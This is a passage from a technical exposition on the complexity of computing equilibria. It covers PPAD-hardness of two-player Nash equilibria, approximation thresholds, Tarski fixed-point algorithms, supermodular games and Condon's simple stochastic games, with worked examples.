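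There is probably no general shortcut to the end of the path. According to *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010), finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke-Howson algorithm can reach from its artificial start is PSPACE-complete. As with End-of-the-Line, this does not settle how hard it is to find an arbitrary equilibrium. Asking for an equilibrium with a particular property also changes the problem. For example, *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium uses a given action.

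### A large game of matching pennies

Chen and Deng proved that finding an exact two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and with Teng they extended the result to approximate equilibria. Their joint proof builds a two-player game directly, without a network of players.

Suppose a calculation has N variables. Alice and Bob each get 2N actions, one pair for each variable. If both choose an action from the same pair, Alice wins 2N³ from Bob. Otherwise neither wins anything. In equilibrium, both players must choose each pair with total probability 1/N, but they can divide it between the two actions as they like. The value of a variable is the probability that Alice plays the first action of its pair, so it lies between 0 and 1/N.

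The construction then adds small payoffs, between 0 and 1, that make the variables obey the calculation. These hardly affect the total weight of each pair. Suppose Alice gave one pair over 1/N³ more weight than another. Bob would then lose over 2 more by choosing the heavier pair than the lighter one, and the added payoffs could offset at most 1 of that. In a well-supported equilibrium with an error of at most 1, he would therefore never choose the heavier pair. Alice would then earn at most 1 from that pair, but at least 2N² from the pair Bob chooses most often. So she would never choose the heavier pair either, contradicting the assumption that she gives it more weight. All of Alice's pairs therefore have weights within 1/N³ of 1/N, and a similar argument applies to Bob's.

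The gadgets resemble those in the network, with Bob doing the work of all the helpers. To make c = a + b, the construction adds these payoffs:

- Alice earns 1 if she and Bob both play the first action of c's pair, or both play the second.
- Bob earns 1 for playing the first action of c's pair when Alice plays the first action of a's pair or of b's pair.
- Bob earns 1 for playing the second action of c's pair when Alice plays the first action of that pair.

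Within c's pair, Bob prefers the first action if a + b is larger than c and the second if it is smaller, while Alice wants to match him. By the same reasoning as for the network's addition gadget, c equals the smaller of a + b and 1/N, with an error of at most 1/N³. Each gadget changes a player's payoffs only for that player's actions in its output's pair, so gadgets with different outputs do not interfere.

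Similar gadgets subtract, compare, copy, multiply by a constant and carry out logical operations, but none multiplies two variables. Bob's payoff for a product would have to depend on two of Alice's choices at once, and she makes only one. No gadget of this kind can compute exact products, because the network for 1/√2 would then give a two-player game with rational payoffs and no rational equilibrium, which is impossible.

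### Why the proof starts in high dimension

A value between 0 and 1/N with an error of 1/N³ has only about 2 log N reliable bits. The three-dimensional Brouwer problem used in the three-player proof needs m bits for each coordinate, so N would have to be exponential in m. Chen, Deng and Teng instead start from a k-dimensional grid of side 8, where each coordinate needs only three bits.

They show that this version is PPAD-complete by folding a planar grid. One fold takes a side with 3a + 5 points and lays it out as a snake with three long rows. This shortens the side to a + 5 points and adds a dimension with 7 points. The points between the rows are coloured so that they create no new solutions. Each fold shortens a side to roughly a third of its length, so the number of folds is proportional to the number of bits in the original coordinates.

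The proof for three players avoids false equilibria near the boundaries between cells by averaging over a cluster of 41³ points, but the size of such a cluster grows exponentially with the dimension. In ten dimensions, it would have 41^10 points, or about 10^16. In k dimensions, Chen, Deng and Teng use only k³ points, on a short diagonal line along which all k coordinates increase together. Each coordinate crosses at most one boundary along the line, so at most k of the points give unreliable results. The cells that the line passes through correspond to at most k + 1 grid points, all corners of one small cube.

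In ten dimensions the line has 1,000 points, at least 990 of them reliable. As in three dimensions, the displacements must nearly cancel in an equilibrium, which is impossible if a colour is missing. Without colour 3, for example, only unreliable results can raise the third coordinate, so colour 0, which lowers every coordinate, occurs at most about ten times. One of the nine remaining colours then occurs at least 109 times, which raises its coordinate too far for the displacements to cancel. So all 11 colours occur, and the corresponding grid points are a solution.

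### Inverse-polynomial precision

Once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an equilibrium with an error of 2/s^12, where s = 2N is the number of actions per player, is accurate enough to recover a solution. Padding the game with more actions extends this to every fixed exponent, so finding an s^(−c)-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete for any c > 0.

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme finds an ε-approximate solution in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. With ε = s^(−c), it would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. So two-player equilibria have no such scheme unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. A hardness proof that covered only exponentially small ε would not rule out such a scheme, because 1/ε would be exponential and the scheme could take exponential time.

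The result also affects a common explanation for why an algorithm with a terrible worst case can work well in practice, which is that its bad cases are rare and isolated. Spielman and Teng proved this for a version of the simplex method for linear programs, showing that it takes polynomial time on average if small random noise is added to any input. Many researchers hoped to prove the same for the Lemke-Howson algorithm. But an equilibrium of a slightly perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so an algorithm that was fast on perturbed games would find approximate equilibria quickly in every game. That is impossible unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. Games with completely random payoffs are easier, and Bárány, Vempala and Vetta found a method that solves them in polynomial time.

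The problem remains PPAD-complete even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Under the same assumption, it has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme even if each row and column of the two payoff tables has at most ten nonzero entries.

### Constant precision

If ε is a constant such as 0.01, the problem is probably easier. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log s)/ε² actions.

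To see why, take an exact equilibrium, draw t actions at random from each player's strategy, and let each player choose uniformly from their own list. The payoff of any action against the other player's list is an average of t independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it differs from the payoff in the exact equilibrium by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−tε²/2). There are 2s actions in total, so if t is larger than 2 ln(4s)/ε², there is a positive probability that no action's payoff changes by more than ε/2. Every action on a list was a best reply in the exact equilibrium, so it is still within ε of the best reply. The uniform strategies on the lists therefore form an ε-approximate equilibrium, and even a well-supported one.

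An algorithm can search for such a pair without knowing the exact equilibrium, by checking all s^(2t) pairs of lists of length t. The running time is s^(O(log s/ε²)), which for fixed ε is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of s but far more slowly than an exponential. With s = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, each list has 67 actions, so there are about 10^402 pairs. Doubling s adds only five or six actions to each list. But if ε is 1/s, the lists have more than s² entries and the method is slower than trying every combination of actions. The algorithm therefore does not conflict with the hardness result for inverse-polynomial errors.

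Chen, Deng and Teng point out that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be PPAD-complete for constant ε, since every problem in PPAD would then have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed ε. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* says that theorists reflexively make such conjectures when they see a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

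Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave strong evidence that for some constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium. Assuming PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time, he proved that the problem requires time s^((log s)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) approaches 0 as s grows. Under this assumption, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm is nearly optimal for that ε.

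*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) derives a similar bound from a stronger assumption, and its construction makes the source of the logarithm in the exponent easiest to see. The construction starts with a network that has r players on each of two sides, where each player has two actions and interacts only with players on the other side. In the two-player game, Alice acts for one side and Bob for the other. Each side is divided into √r blocks of √r players, and Alice and Bob each name a block on their own side and choose an action for every player in it. Each therefore has s = √r · 2^(√r) actions, so log s is roughly √r. If solving the network takes time about 2^r, solving the two-player game must take about 2^((log s)²), which equals s^(log s).

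When ε is constant, Alice and Bob lose little by choosing badly for a small fraction of the blocks. The network must therefore be hard to solve even if a constant fraction of its players may do badly. This assumption is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, in a form strong enough to give a time bound. Rubinstein proved the lower bound without that conjecture by adapting techniques from probabilistically checkable proofs. He also showed unconditionally that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires a number of payoff queries exponential in the number of players.

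### Which constants are hard with many players

Rubinstein's theorem does not identify the constant, but *Pure-Circuit* gives explicit constants for networks of players. Hardness proofs for networks usually start from a system of gates like the one that Chen, Deng and Teng simulate, in which each gate may have an error of ε. Rubinstein had proved that finding values that satisfy the gates to within this error is PPAD-hard for some small unknown ε. *Pure-Circuit* proves this for every ε below 0.1.

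The proof uses a new problem, also called Pure-Circuit, that contains no real numbers. Each node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "undetermined". The logical gates only have to be correct when their inputs determine the answer. A gate called PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1. The problem is PPAD-complete with PURIFY, but without it, setting every node to ⊥ would be a solution. A tree of PURIFY gates turns one undetermined value into many values, at most one of which is undetermined, so it can replace the averaging over nearby points.

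The problem leads to an exact threshold for networks in which each player has two actions and adds up separate payoffs from each neighbour. Finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, and a polynomial-time algorithm achieves 1/3. We can see where 1/3 comes from by building a PURIFY gate for ε = 0.3. Let the input player play 1 with probability p, and let the output players V and W earn the following:

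| | Playing 0 when the input plays 0 | Playing 1 when the input plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 0.31 |
| W | 0.31 | 1 |

All other payoffs are 0. V can mix its actions only if their expected payoffs, 1 − p and 0.31p, differ by at most 0.3. This happens for p between about 0.53 and 0.99. By symmetry, W can mix only for p between about 0.01 and 0.47. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one output is always 0 or 1. The ranges widen as ε rises, and meet at 1/2 when ε = 1/3.

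These thresholds do not carry over to two players, because combining many players into one divides the error among them.

### The best polynomial-time approximations

For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou give a simple method for finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/2. The method starts with any action for Alice, finds Bob's best reply to it, and then finds Alice's best reply to Bob's action. Bob plays his reply, and Alice plays each of her two actions with probability 1/2. Alice's second action is a best reply to Bob's action, so she can gain by switching only when she would have played her first. Bob's action is a best reply to Alice's first action, so he can gain only when she plays her second. Each player can therefore gain at most 1 half the time, or 1/2 on average.

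In 2008, Tsaknakis and Spirakis gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a 0.3393-approximate Nash equilibrium. It gradually changes both strategies to reduce the most that either player could gain by switching. When no small change helps, it instead combines the strategies it has found. This remained the record until 2022, when Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the last step and reached 1/3 + δ for any constant δ > 0 (*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*). Better analysis alone could not improve either result, since there are games on which the algorithms do no better than their guarantees.

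*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) reduced the error to about 0.30954 + δ by combining the strategies in a new way. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

*Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) does slightly better for symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and swapping their roles changes nothing. Finding an exact equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is still PPAD-complete in these games. Let A(i, j) be the payoff for playing i against j. Jaillet and Farina first solve a zero-sum game in which one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks an action h, and the first player wins A(i, h) − A(h, j) from the second. Let v be the first player's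 expected winnings when both play optimally.

If both players of the original game use the second player's optimal strategy, neither can gain more than v by changing. The first player's optimal way of choosing i gives another strategy, which earns at least 2v against itself. Since no payoff exceeds 1, neither player can gain more than 1 − 2v by switching from it when both use it. Either v or 1 − 2v is at most 1/3, so one of the two strategies gives a 1/3-approximate equilibrium. If neither meets a smaller target, the algorithm repeatedly mixes in strategies from further zero-sum games. Doing this once lowers the guarantee to about 0.323, doing it thirteen times lowers it to 0.3, and with more repetitions it approaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

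Well-supported equilibria are harder to approximate. For general two-player games, the best guaranteed ε fell from 2/3 in 2010 to 0.6528 in 2019, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) lowered it to 1/2. For ordinary approximate equilibria, PPAD-ETH implies that polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve every positive ε, but nobody knows the exact limit between 0 and 0.30954.

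## Tarski fixed points of a map given as a circuit

Dang and colleagues conjecture that the Tarski problem is PPAD-complete when the dimension is variable. Proving this requires reductions in both directions between the problem and End-of-the-Line. Etessami and colleagues reduced the Tarski problem to End-of-the-Line, but nobody has found a reduction in the other direction. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) gives cryptographic evidence that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not give a reduction from End-of-the-Line.

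In the definition by Etessami and colleagues, the side length n is a power of two, and the circuit for the map f has k log n input bits and as many output bits. A solution is either a fixed point or a violation, meaning a pair of points x ≤ y with f(x) ≰ f(y). Batziou and colleagues also let the sides of the grid differ in length.

Violations count as solutions because it is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit computes a non-monotone map. To show hardness, take a Boolean formula in m variables and define a map f on the integers from 0 to 2^m. Let f(0) = 1. For x ≥ 1, let f(x) = 0 if x − 1, read as an assignment, satisfies the formula, and let f(x) = 1 otherwise. This map is monotone exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A non-monotone map may still have fixed points, in which case either a fixed point or a violation is a valid solution.

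### Climbing from the bottom

The simplest algorithm starts at the bottom corner of the grid, a = (1, …, 1), and applies f repeatedly. No point of the grid is lower than a, so a ≤ f(a). If f is monotone, applying it to both sides gives f(a) ≤ f(f(a)), and so on. No coordinate decreases, and at least one increases at every step until the algorithm reaches a fixed point. Each of the k coordinates can increase by at most n − 1 in total, so this takes at most k(n − 1) steps. The argument also proves Tarski's theorem for grids.

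If f is not monotone, the climb may reach a point x where f(x) ≥ x fails. Let w be the point just before x, so that f(w) = x and w ≤ x. Then f(w) ≤ f(x) fails, so the pair w, x is a violation of monotonicity.

*The Mystery Deepens* notes that the climb can take on the order of nk steps. One example uses a staircase of points that runs from the bottom corner to the top corner, raising one coordinate by 1 at each step. The map f sends each point to the stair after the highest stair at or below it, and fixes the top corner. This map is monotone, and the climb visits every stair.

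The climb always ends at the least fixed point of a monotone map. If p is any fixed point, then a ≤ p, so f(a) ≤ f(p) = p, and the climb stays at or below p. Similarly, going down from the top corner leads to the greatest fixed point.

For an example on the eight-by-eight grid, let

f(x, y) = (⌊(x + y)/2⌋ + 1, ⌊x/2⌋ + 2),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and any first coordinate above 8 becomes 8. Raising x or y never lowers either coordinate of the result, so f is monotone. The climb goes through (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,3) and (4,4) to (5,4), which is a fixed point. From the top, f sends (8,8) to (8,6), which is also a fixed point. The map has two more, (6,5) and (7,5).

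### Discarding most of the grid

The recursive binary search of Dang and colleagues uses monotonicity to discard many points at once. If the search finds a point x with f(x) ≥ x, then every point y above x satisfies f(y) ≥ f(x) ≥ x, so f maps the set of points above x into itself. That set is a smaller grid, so by Tarski's theorem it contains a fixed point. The search can discard all other points, including those neither above nor below x. It can even keep only the points above f(x), because f(y) ≥ f(x) holds for them too. Similarly, if f(x) ≤ x, it can keep only the points below f(x).

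In one dimension, evaluating f at any point x narrows the search, since f(x) is always at least x or at most x. In two dimensions, f may raise one coordinate and lower the other, as when the example map sends (1,8) to (5,2), and such a point doesn't narrow the search. The algorithm therefore fixes the second coordinate at a middle value m and uses ordinary binary search along that row to find a point whose first coordinate f leaves unchanged. Since f can change only the second coordinate of this point, its image is above it, below it, or equal to it.

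On the example map, the search takes three rounds. In the first round, it searches row 4, starting at (4,4). The map sends this point to (5,4), so the search continues to the right, between columns 5 and 8, and tries (6,4).

| Row | Queries | What f does to the last point | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | f(4,4) = (5,4), f(6,4) = (6,5) | Raises it | From (6,5) to (8,8) |
| 6 | f(7,6) = (7,5) | Lowers it | From (6,5) to (7,5) |
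| 5 | f(6,5) = (6,5) | Leaves it fixed | |

The first round cuts the grid from 64 points to 12, and the second cuts it to 2. The search finds a fixed point with four queries, but it discards the least fixed point, (5,4), in the first round and the greatest, (8,6), in the second. Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point in the part the search keeps, but other fixed points may lie in the part it discards.

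Each round at least halves the number of rows, so there are at most 1 + log n rounds, and each needs at most 1 + log n queries within its row. In k dimensions, the search fixes the last coordinate at a middle value and calls itself to find a point whose other k − 1 coordinates the map leaves unchanged. Each additional dimension multiplies the number of queries by about log n, so the total is on the order of (log n)^k for fixed k.

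The search must also handle maps that are not monotone. Suppose the circuit in the example sent (7,6) to (5,5) instead of to (7,5). The point (5,5) is outside the part of the grid that the search kept, where every first coordinate is at least 6. The search kept that part because f(6,4) = (6,5). Since (6,4) ≤ (7,6) but (6,5) ≤ (5,5) fails, the points (6,4) and (7,6) are a violation of monotonicity. *A faster algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points* (2020) uses such checks to return a violation whenever two queried midpoints have images in the wrong order.

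### Extreme fixed points and uniqueness

Tarski's theorem also guarantees that a monotone map has a least and a greatest fixed point, which Etessami and colleagues describe as especially useful in economics. If the two coincide, the map has only one fixed point. Finding either of them, or deciding whether they coincide, is much harder than finding an arbitrary fixed point.

Dang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a known fixed point is the only one is coNP-hard in the polynomial function model. They reduced from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every three-literal clause of a formula. The map f that Etessami and colleagues use for least fixed points gives a short version of the argument. For a 3-SAT formula in m variables, f fixes the top number, 2^m, and every smaller number that encodes a satisfying assignment, and raises all other numbers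 by 1.

If x < y, then f(x) ≤ x + 1 ≤ y ≤ f(y), so f is monotone for every formula. The top number is always a fixed point, and it is the only one exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Testing whether the fixed point is unique is therefore at least as hard as testing unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete.

For instance, suppose m = 3 and 101 is the only satisfying assignment. The map fixes 5 and 8 and raises the other seven numbers by 1. The least fixed point is 5, which in binary is the satisfying assignment 101. Finding the least fixed point is therefore NP-hard, and reversing the order gives the same result for the greatest fixed point.

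Neither result shows that finding some fixed point is hard. In the uniqueness question the algorithm already has one, and in the reduction the top number is always one. If we run binary search on this map for a formula with 100 variables, every query that misses a satisfying assignment returns x + 1, so the search continues in the upper half. After about 100 queries it has reached either the top or a satisfying assignment. Both are fixed points, so it has solved the Tarski problem, but it has tried only about 100 of the roughly 10^30 assignments.

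A fixed point always exists, and checking one takes a single run of the circuit. The Tarski problem, like every total search problem whose solutions are easy to check, therefore cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The related questions of whether a fixed point is the least or the only one are hard. To confirm either, an algorithm must rule out all other fixed points, and in general no short certificate for this is known.

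The hardness of finding extreme fixed points also depends on the grid having long sides. If n is at most polynomial in the input length, climbing from the bottom to the least fixed point and descending from the top to the greatest both take polynomial time, even when k is part of the input. The two points are equal exactly when the fixed point is unique.

### Membership in PLS

In a PLS problem, every candidate has a value, and a solution is a candidate that no neighbour beats. For the Tarski problem, Etessami and colleagues turn the climb from the bottom into a local search. There are two kinds of candidates:

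- Every point x with x ≤ f(x) is a candidate. Its value is the sum of its coordinates.
- Every violation is a candidate. Its value is kn + 1, which is higher than the value of any point.

A point x has exactly one neighbour, and a violation has none. If f(x) ≤ f(f(x)), the neighbour of x is f(x), which is then also a candidate. Otherwise the neighbour is the pair of x and f(x), which is a violation because x ≤ f(x) but f(x) ≤ f(f(x)) fails.

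The bottom corner is always a candidate, so the search can start there. If x is a candidate but not a fixed point, f raises at least one of its coordinates and lowers none. The neighbour of x, whether it is f(x) or a violation, then has a higher value than x. So the local optima are exactly the fixed points and the violations. Each step that PLS requires takes only a few runs of the circuit and some comparisons, which completes the proof.

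In the eight-by-eight example, the values along the climb are 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the local search stops at (5,4). But any local optimum solves the PLS problem. The point (6,4) is also a candidate, because f sends it to (6,5), and this neighbour is a solution that the climb from the bottom never reaches. If the problem required the point where that climb ends, the solution would be the least fixed point, which is NP-hard to find.

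This climb does not show that the problem is in PPAD, because climbs can merge. In the example, (1,1) and (1,2) are both candidates, and f sends both to (2,2). End-of-the-Line allows each node at most one incoming edge and requires a circuit that computes the previous node.

### From a monotone map to a Brouwer map

Etessami and colleagues call the problem's membership in PPAD surprising. Their proof extends f to a continuous map on the whole box [1, n]^k and then uses Brouwer's theorem, even though f can map neighbouring points to points that are far apart.

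Between grid points, the continuous map F is a weighted average of values of f, with weights determined by Freudenthal's standard way of cutting a cube into simplices. To evaluate F at (3.7, 5.2), we start at (3,5), where both coordinates are rounded down, and raise the coordinates by 1 in turn, beginning with the one that has the larger fractional part. This gives the corners (3,5), (4,5) and (4,6), and the point (3.7, 5.2) is their average with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. F(3.7, 5.2) is the average of f at these corners with the same weights. In k dimensions, a simplex has k + 1 corners, so the calculation needs at most k + 1 runs of the circuit, even though the cube has 2^k corners.

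F is continuous and maps the box to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. It is also linear on each simplex. Etessami and Yannakakis had shown that finding an exact fixed point of such a piecewise linear map is in PPAD, so there is no approximation error.

However, a fixed point of F may be far from every fixed point of f. Suppose that f maps the numbers 1 to 4 to 1 and the numbers 5 to 8 to 8. Then F(4.5) is the average of 1 and 8, which is 4.5, but the only fixed points of f are 1 and 8. Still, 4.5 lies between two neighbouring numbers, 4 and 5, that f moves apart. Since f lowers 4, it has a fixed point below 4, and since f raises 5, it has a fixed point above 5.

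The same thing happens in every dimension, because the corners of each simplex lie one above another. Let z be a fixed point of F. Among the corners with positive weight at z, let v be the lowest and u the highest. Then v is z with every coordinate rounded down, and u is z with every coordinate rounded up.

If f is monotone, f(v) is at or below the images of all these corners, and therefore at or below their average, which is F(z) = z. The coordinates of f(v) are whole numbers, so f(v) is also at or below z rounded down, which gives f(v) ≤ v. Similarly, f(u) ≥ u.

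The direction of the cuts matters. On the two-by-two grid, let f be the monotone map that swaps (1,2) and (2,1) and fixes the other two points. If we cut the square along the line from (1,2) to (2,1), the interpolated map fixes the centre, because the centre is the average of the two swapped points. But neither point is above or below its image, so we cannot use the centre to decide where to search. Freudenthal's cut runs from (1,1) to (2,2), which are both fixed points of f.

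### Shrinking the grid

If z has whole-number coordinates, then u = v = z, and z is a fixed point of f. Otherwise u and v differ. By the discarding argument, f has a fixed point among the points at or below v and another among the points at or above u. These two sets don't overlap, so the smaller contains at most half of the grid. The algorithm keeps the smaller set, which is again a grid, interpolates f on it and finds another Brouwer fixed point.

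A grid with n^k points can be halved at most k log n times before only one point remains, so the number of rounds is polynomial even when k is part of the input. With n = 2^20 and k = 20, there are at most about 400 rounds. The algorithm is still not fast, because each round requires solving a PPAD problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

If f is not monotone, f(v) ≤ v may fail. Then f(v) is larger than z in some coordinate. Since z is the average of the corners' images, some corner w has an image smaller than f(v) in that coordinate. Because v is the lowest corner, v ≤ w, so v and w violate monotonicity. The algorithm finds w by checking at most k + 1 corners. If f(u) ≥ u fails, it finds a violation that includes u in the same way.

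In later rounds, a map that isn't monotone can also send points outside the smaller grid. F must map its box to itself for Brouwer's theorem to apply, so the algorithm moves any out-of-range coordinate to the nearest allowed value. After finding a fixed point of F, it checks whether this adjustment changed the image of any corner it used. Suppose the smaller grid consists of the points above u, and f sends one of its points, y, to a point that is not above u. Then u ≤ y, but f(u) ≤ f(y) fails because u ≤ f(u), so u and y violate monotonicity. A similar argument covers the upper boundary. If the adjustment changed none of these images, the argument for u and v applies as before.

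### Combining many calls into one

So far, the proof shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the Tarski problem if it may call a solver for PPAD problems many times, with each call depending on earlier answers. Membership in PPAD requires a reduction to a single instance of End-of-the-Line. Etessami and colleagues obtain this reduction from a theorem of Buss and Johnson, recounted in *On the Complexity of Modulo-q Arguments and the Chevalley-Warning Theorem* (2019), that repeated calls add no power over a single call for PPAD, PPADS, PPA and PLS.

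Not every class of total search problems has this property. PPP contains the problems whose solutions exist by the pigeonhole principle, as with the town that has more people than houses. *Black-Box PWPP Is Not Turing-Closed* (2026) reports that Fleming, Grosser and colleagues proved that repeated calls add power for PPP in the oracle model.

For PPAD, we can see why two calls are no more powerful than one by joining their graphs. Let G be the graph of the first call. Each solution w of G determines a second graph, H(w), which has its own given start. The combined graph contains G and a separate copy of H(w) for every solution w, connected as follows:

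- If w is the end of a path in G, an edge leads from w to the given start of H(w).
- If w is the start of a path in G other than the given one, all the edges of H(w) reverse direction, and an edge leads from the given start of H(w) to w.

An edge now connects each solution w of G to the given start of H(w), so neither is an endpoint any more. Apart from the given start of G, the only remaining endpoints are the other endpoints of the graphs H(w). Each encodes a solution w of G and a solution of H(w), which are what the two calls would have returned. We can compute the next and previous nodes in the combined graph in polynomial time by running the circuits for G and H(w) and checking whether w is a solution.

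Each further call adds another layer of graphs in the same way. For the Tarski problem with n = 2^20 and k = 20, a node in the last layer records about 400 earlier answers. The combined graph is very large, but each node has a description of polynomial length, so the result is a single instance of End-of-the-Line.

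## Games whose solution is a Tarski fixed point

Economists use Tarski's theorem mostly for supermodular games, in which each player gains more from choosing a higher action when the others do the same. For example, a firm has more reason to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs, and a company gains more from investing in a new standard when other companies invest in it too.

In the version that matters for computation, each player's strategy is a point on a grid, such as a list of prices or investment levels. For two points x and x', let x ∧ x' take the smaller value in each coordinate and x ∨ x' the larger. A game is supermodular if every player's payoff u satisfies two conditions:

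- Increasing differences: the gain from raising your own strategy never falls when other players raise theirs.
- Supermodularity: u(x) + u(x') ≤ u(x ∧ x') + u(x ∨ x') for any two of your strategies x and x', with the other players' strategies fixed.

Supermodularity means that raising one coordinate of your strategy never makes raising another less attractive. It always holds if your strategy is a single number.

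Etessami and colleagues give the example of businesses looking for partners. Each business earns its own effort times the total effort of the others, minus the cost of its effort. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose an effort of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which costs 0, 1, 3 or 5 respectively. Alice's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are the same with the roles exchanged.

| Bob's effort | Alice 0 | Alice 1 | Alice 2 | Alice 3 | Alice's best responses |
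|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Alice's smallest best responses to Bob's efforts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so they never fall as his effort rises. The map that replaces each player's effort with the smallest best response to the other's has two fixed points, (0,0) and (3,3). Both are equilibria, since each player is giving a best response. Alice and Bob each earn 4 at (3,3) and nothing at (0,0), but at (0,0) neither can gain by changing effort alone. The game also has equilibria at (1,1) and (2,2), which are not fixed points of the map because a smaller effort is also a best response for each player there.

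Least best responses are monotone in every supermodular game. Let x be the least best response to y, and x' the least best response to some higher y'. Suppose x ≤ x' fails. Then x ∧ x' is lower than x, so it has a strictly lower payoff than x against y. By increasing differences, the same is true against y'. By supermodularity, x ∨ x' then has a strictly higher payoff than x' against y', which is impossible because x' is a best response.

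So if we have a program that computes least best responses, finding a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, is a Tarski problem. Its dimension is the total number of coordinates in all the players' strategies. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. It is not supermodular because, if heads counts as the higher action, Bob's gain from showing heads falls when Alice switches to heads.

### From a monotone map to a game

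Etessami and colleagues also proved the converse, that any Tarski instance reduces to a two-player supermodular game. Given a monotone map f on [n]^k, let Alice choose a grid point a and Bob a grid point b. Alice loses the squared distance between a and b, and Bob loses the squared distance between b and f(a). Alice's best response is a = b, and Bob's is b = f(a). In an equilibrium both hold, so a = f(a) and a is a fixed point of f.

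This game is supermodular. When the square in Bob's payoff is expanded, only the terms 2·b_i·f_i(a), one for each coordinate i, involve both players. Since f is monotone, raising a never lowers f_i(a), so it never reduces Bob's gain from raising b_i. If f is not monotone, Bob's best response is not monotone either, and any violation of monotonicity in his best response is also a violation in f. With the eight-by-eight map from the previous section, Alice and Bob retrace the climb to (5,4) if they start at (1,1) and take turns responding.

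The same reduction carries over the hardness of extreme fixed points, so it is NP-hard to find the lowest equilibrium of a supermodular game.

With two players, the dimension that matters for the search is that of the player with fewer coordinates. Suppose Alice chooses a single number from 1 to n and Bob chooses a point with many coordinates. Taking Bob's best response to a number x, and then Alice's best response to that, gives a monotone map from the numbers 1 to n to themselves. Binary search finds a fixed point of this map in about log n steps, however many coordinates Bob has. The fixed point and Bob's best response to it form an equilibrium.

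### Condon's simple stochastic games

In a simple stochastic game, two players called Max and Min move a token around a directed graph. Max chooses the next node at some nodes, Min chooses at others, and a fair coin decides at the rest. Max wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target, and Min wants to minimise it. The value of a node is this probability when the token starts there and both play optimally. Consider a game with four nodes, a target and a dead end:

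- From A, Max moves to C or D.
- From B, Min moves to A or D.
- From C, a coin sends the token to the target or to B.
- From D, a coin sends the token to A or to the dead end.

Writing a, b, c and d for the values of the nodes, we get

a = max(c, d), b = min(a, d), c = 1/2 + b/2, d = a/2.

Since c is at least 1/2 and d is at most 1/2, Max moves from A to C, which gives a = c. Min moves from B to D because d = a/2, which gives b = a/2. The equation for c then becomes a = 1/2 + a/4, so the value is 2/3 at A and C, and 1/3 at B and D.

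A maximum, minimum or average never decreases when its inputs increase, so the right-hand sides define a monotone map on the four-dimensional cube. In general, a game with N nodes gives a monotone map in N dimensions.

However, the equations can have false solutions if play can go on forever. Suppose Max can move from A to B or to the dead end, and Min can move from B to A or to the target. The equations for the values a and b of these positions are a = max(b, 0) and b = min(a, 1), so any a = b between 0 and 1 is a solution. The true value is 0, because Min can always send the token back to A. A Tarski algorithm might return any of these fixed points, and finding the least one is NP-hard for monotone maps in general.

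Condon fixes this by altering the game so that Max loses with a tiny probability δ before each move. The map then multiplies distances by at most 1 − δ, so it has only one fixed point. An exponentially small δ is enough to ensure that optimal strategies for the altered game are also optimal for the original.

Next, we round the map down to a grid with spacing 1/n. In the four-node game, which always ends, even without Condon's change, the rounded map for n = 100 has the single fixed point (0.66, 0.33, 0.66, 0.33). These numbers are accurate enough to show that Max should move from A to C and Min from B to D. Once we know the players' choices, the equations are linear, and solving them gives the exact values.

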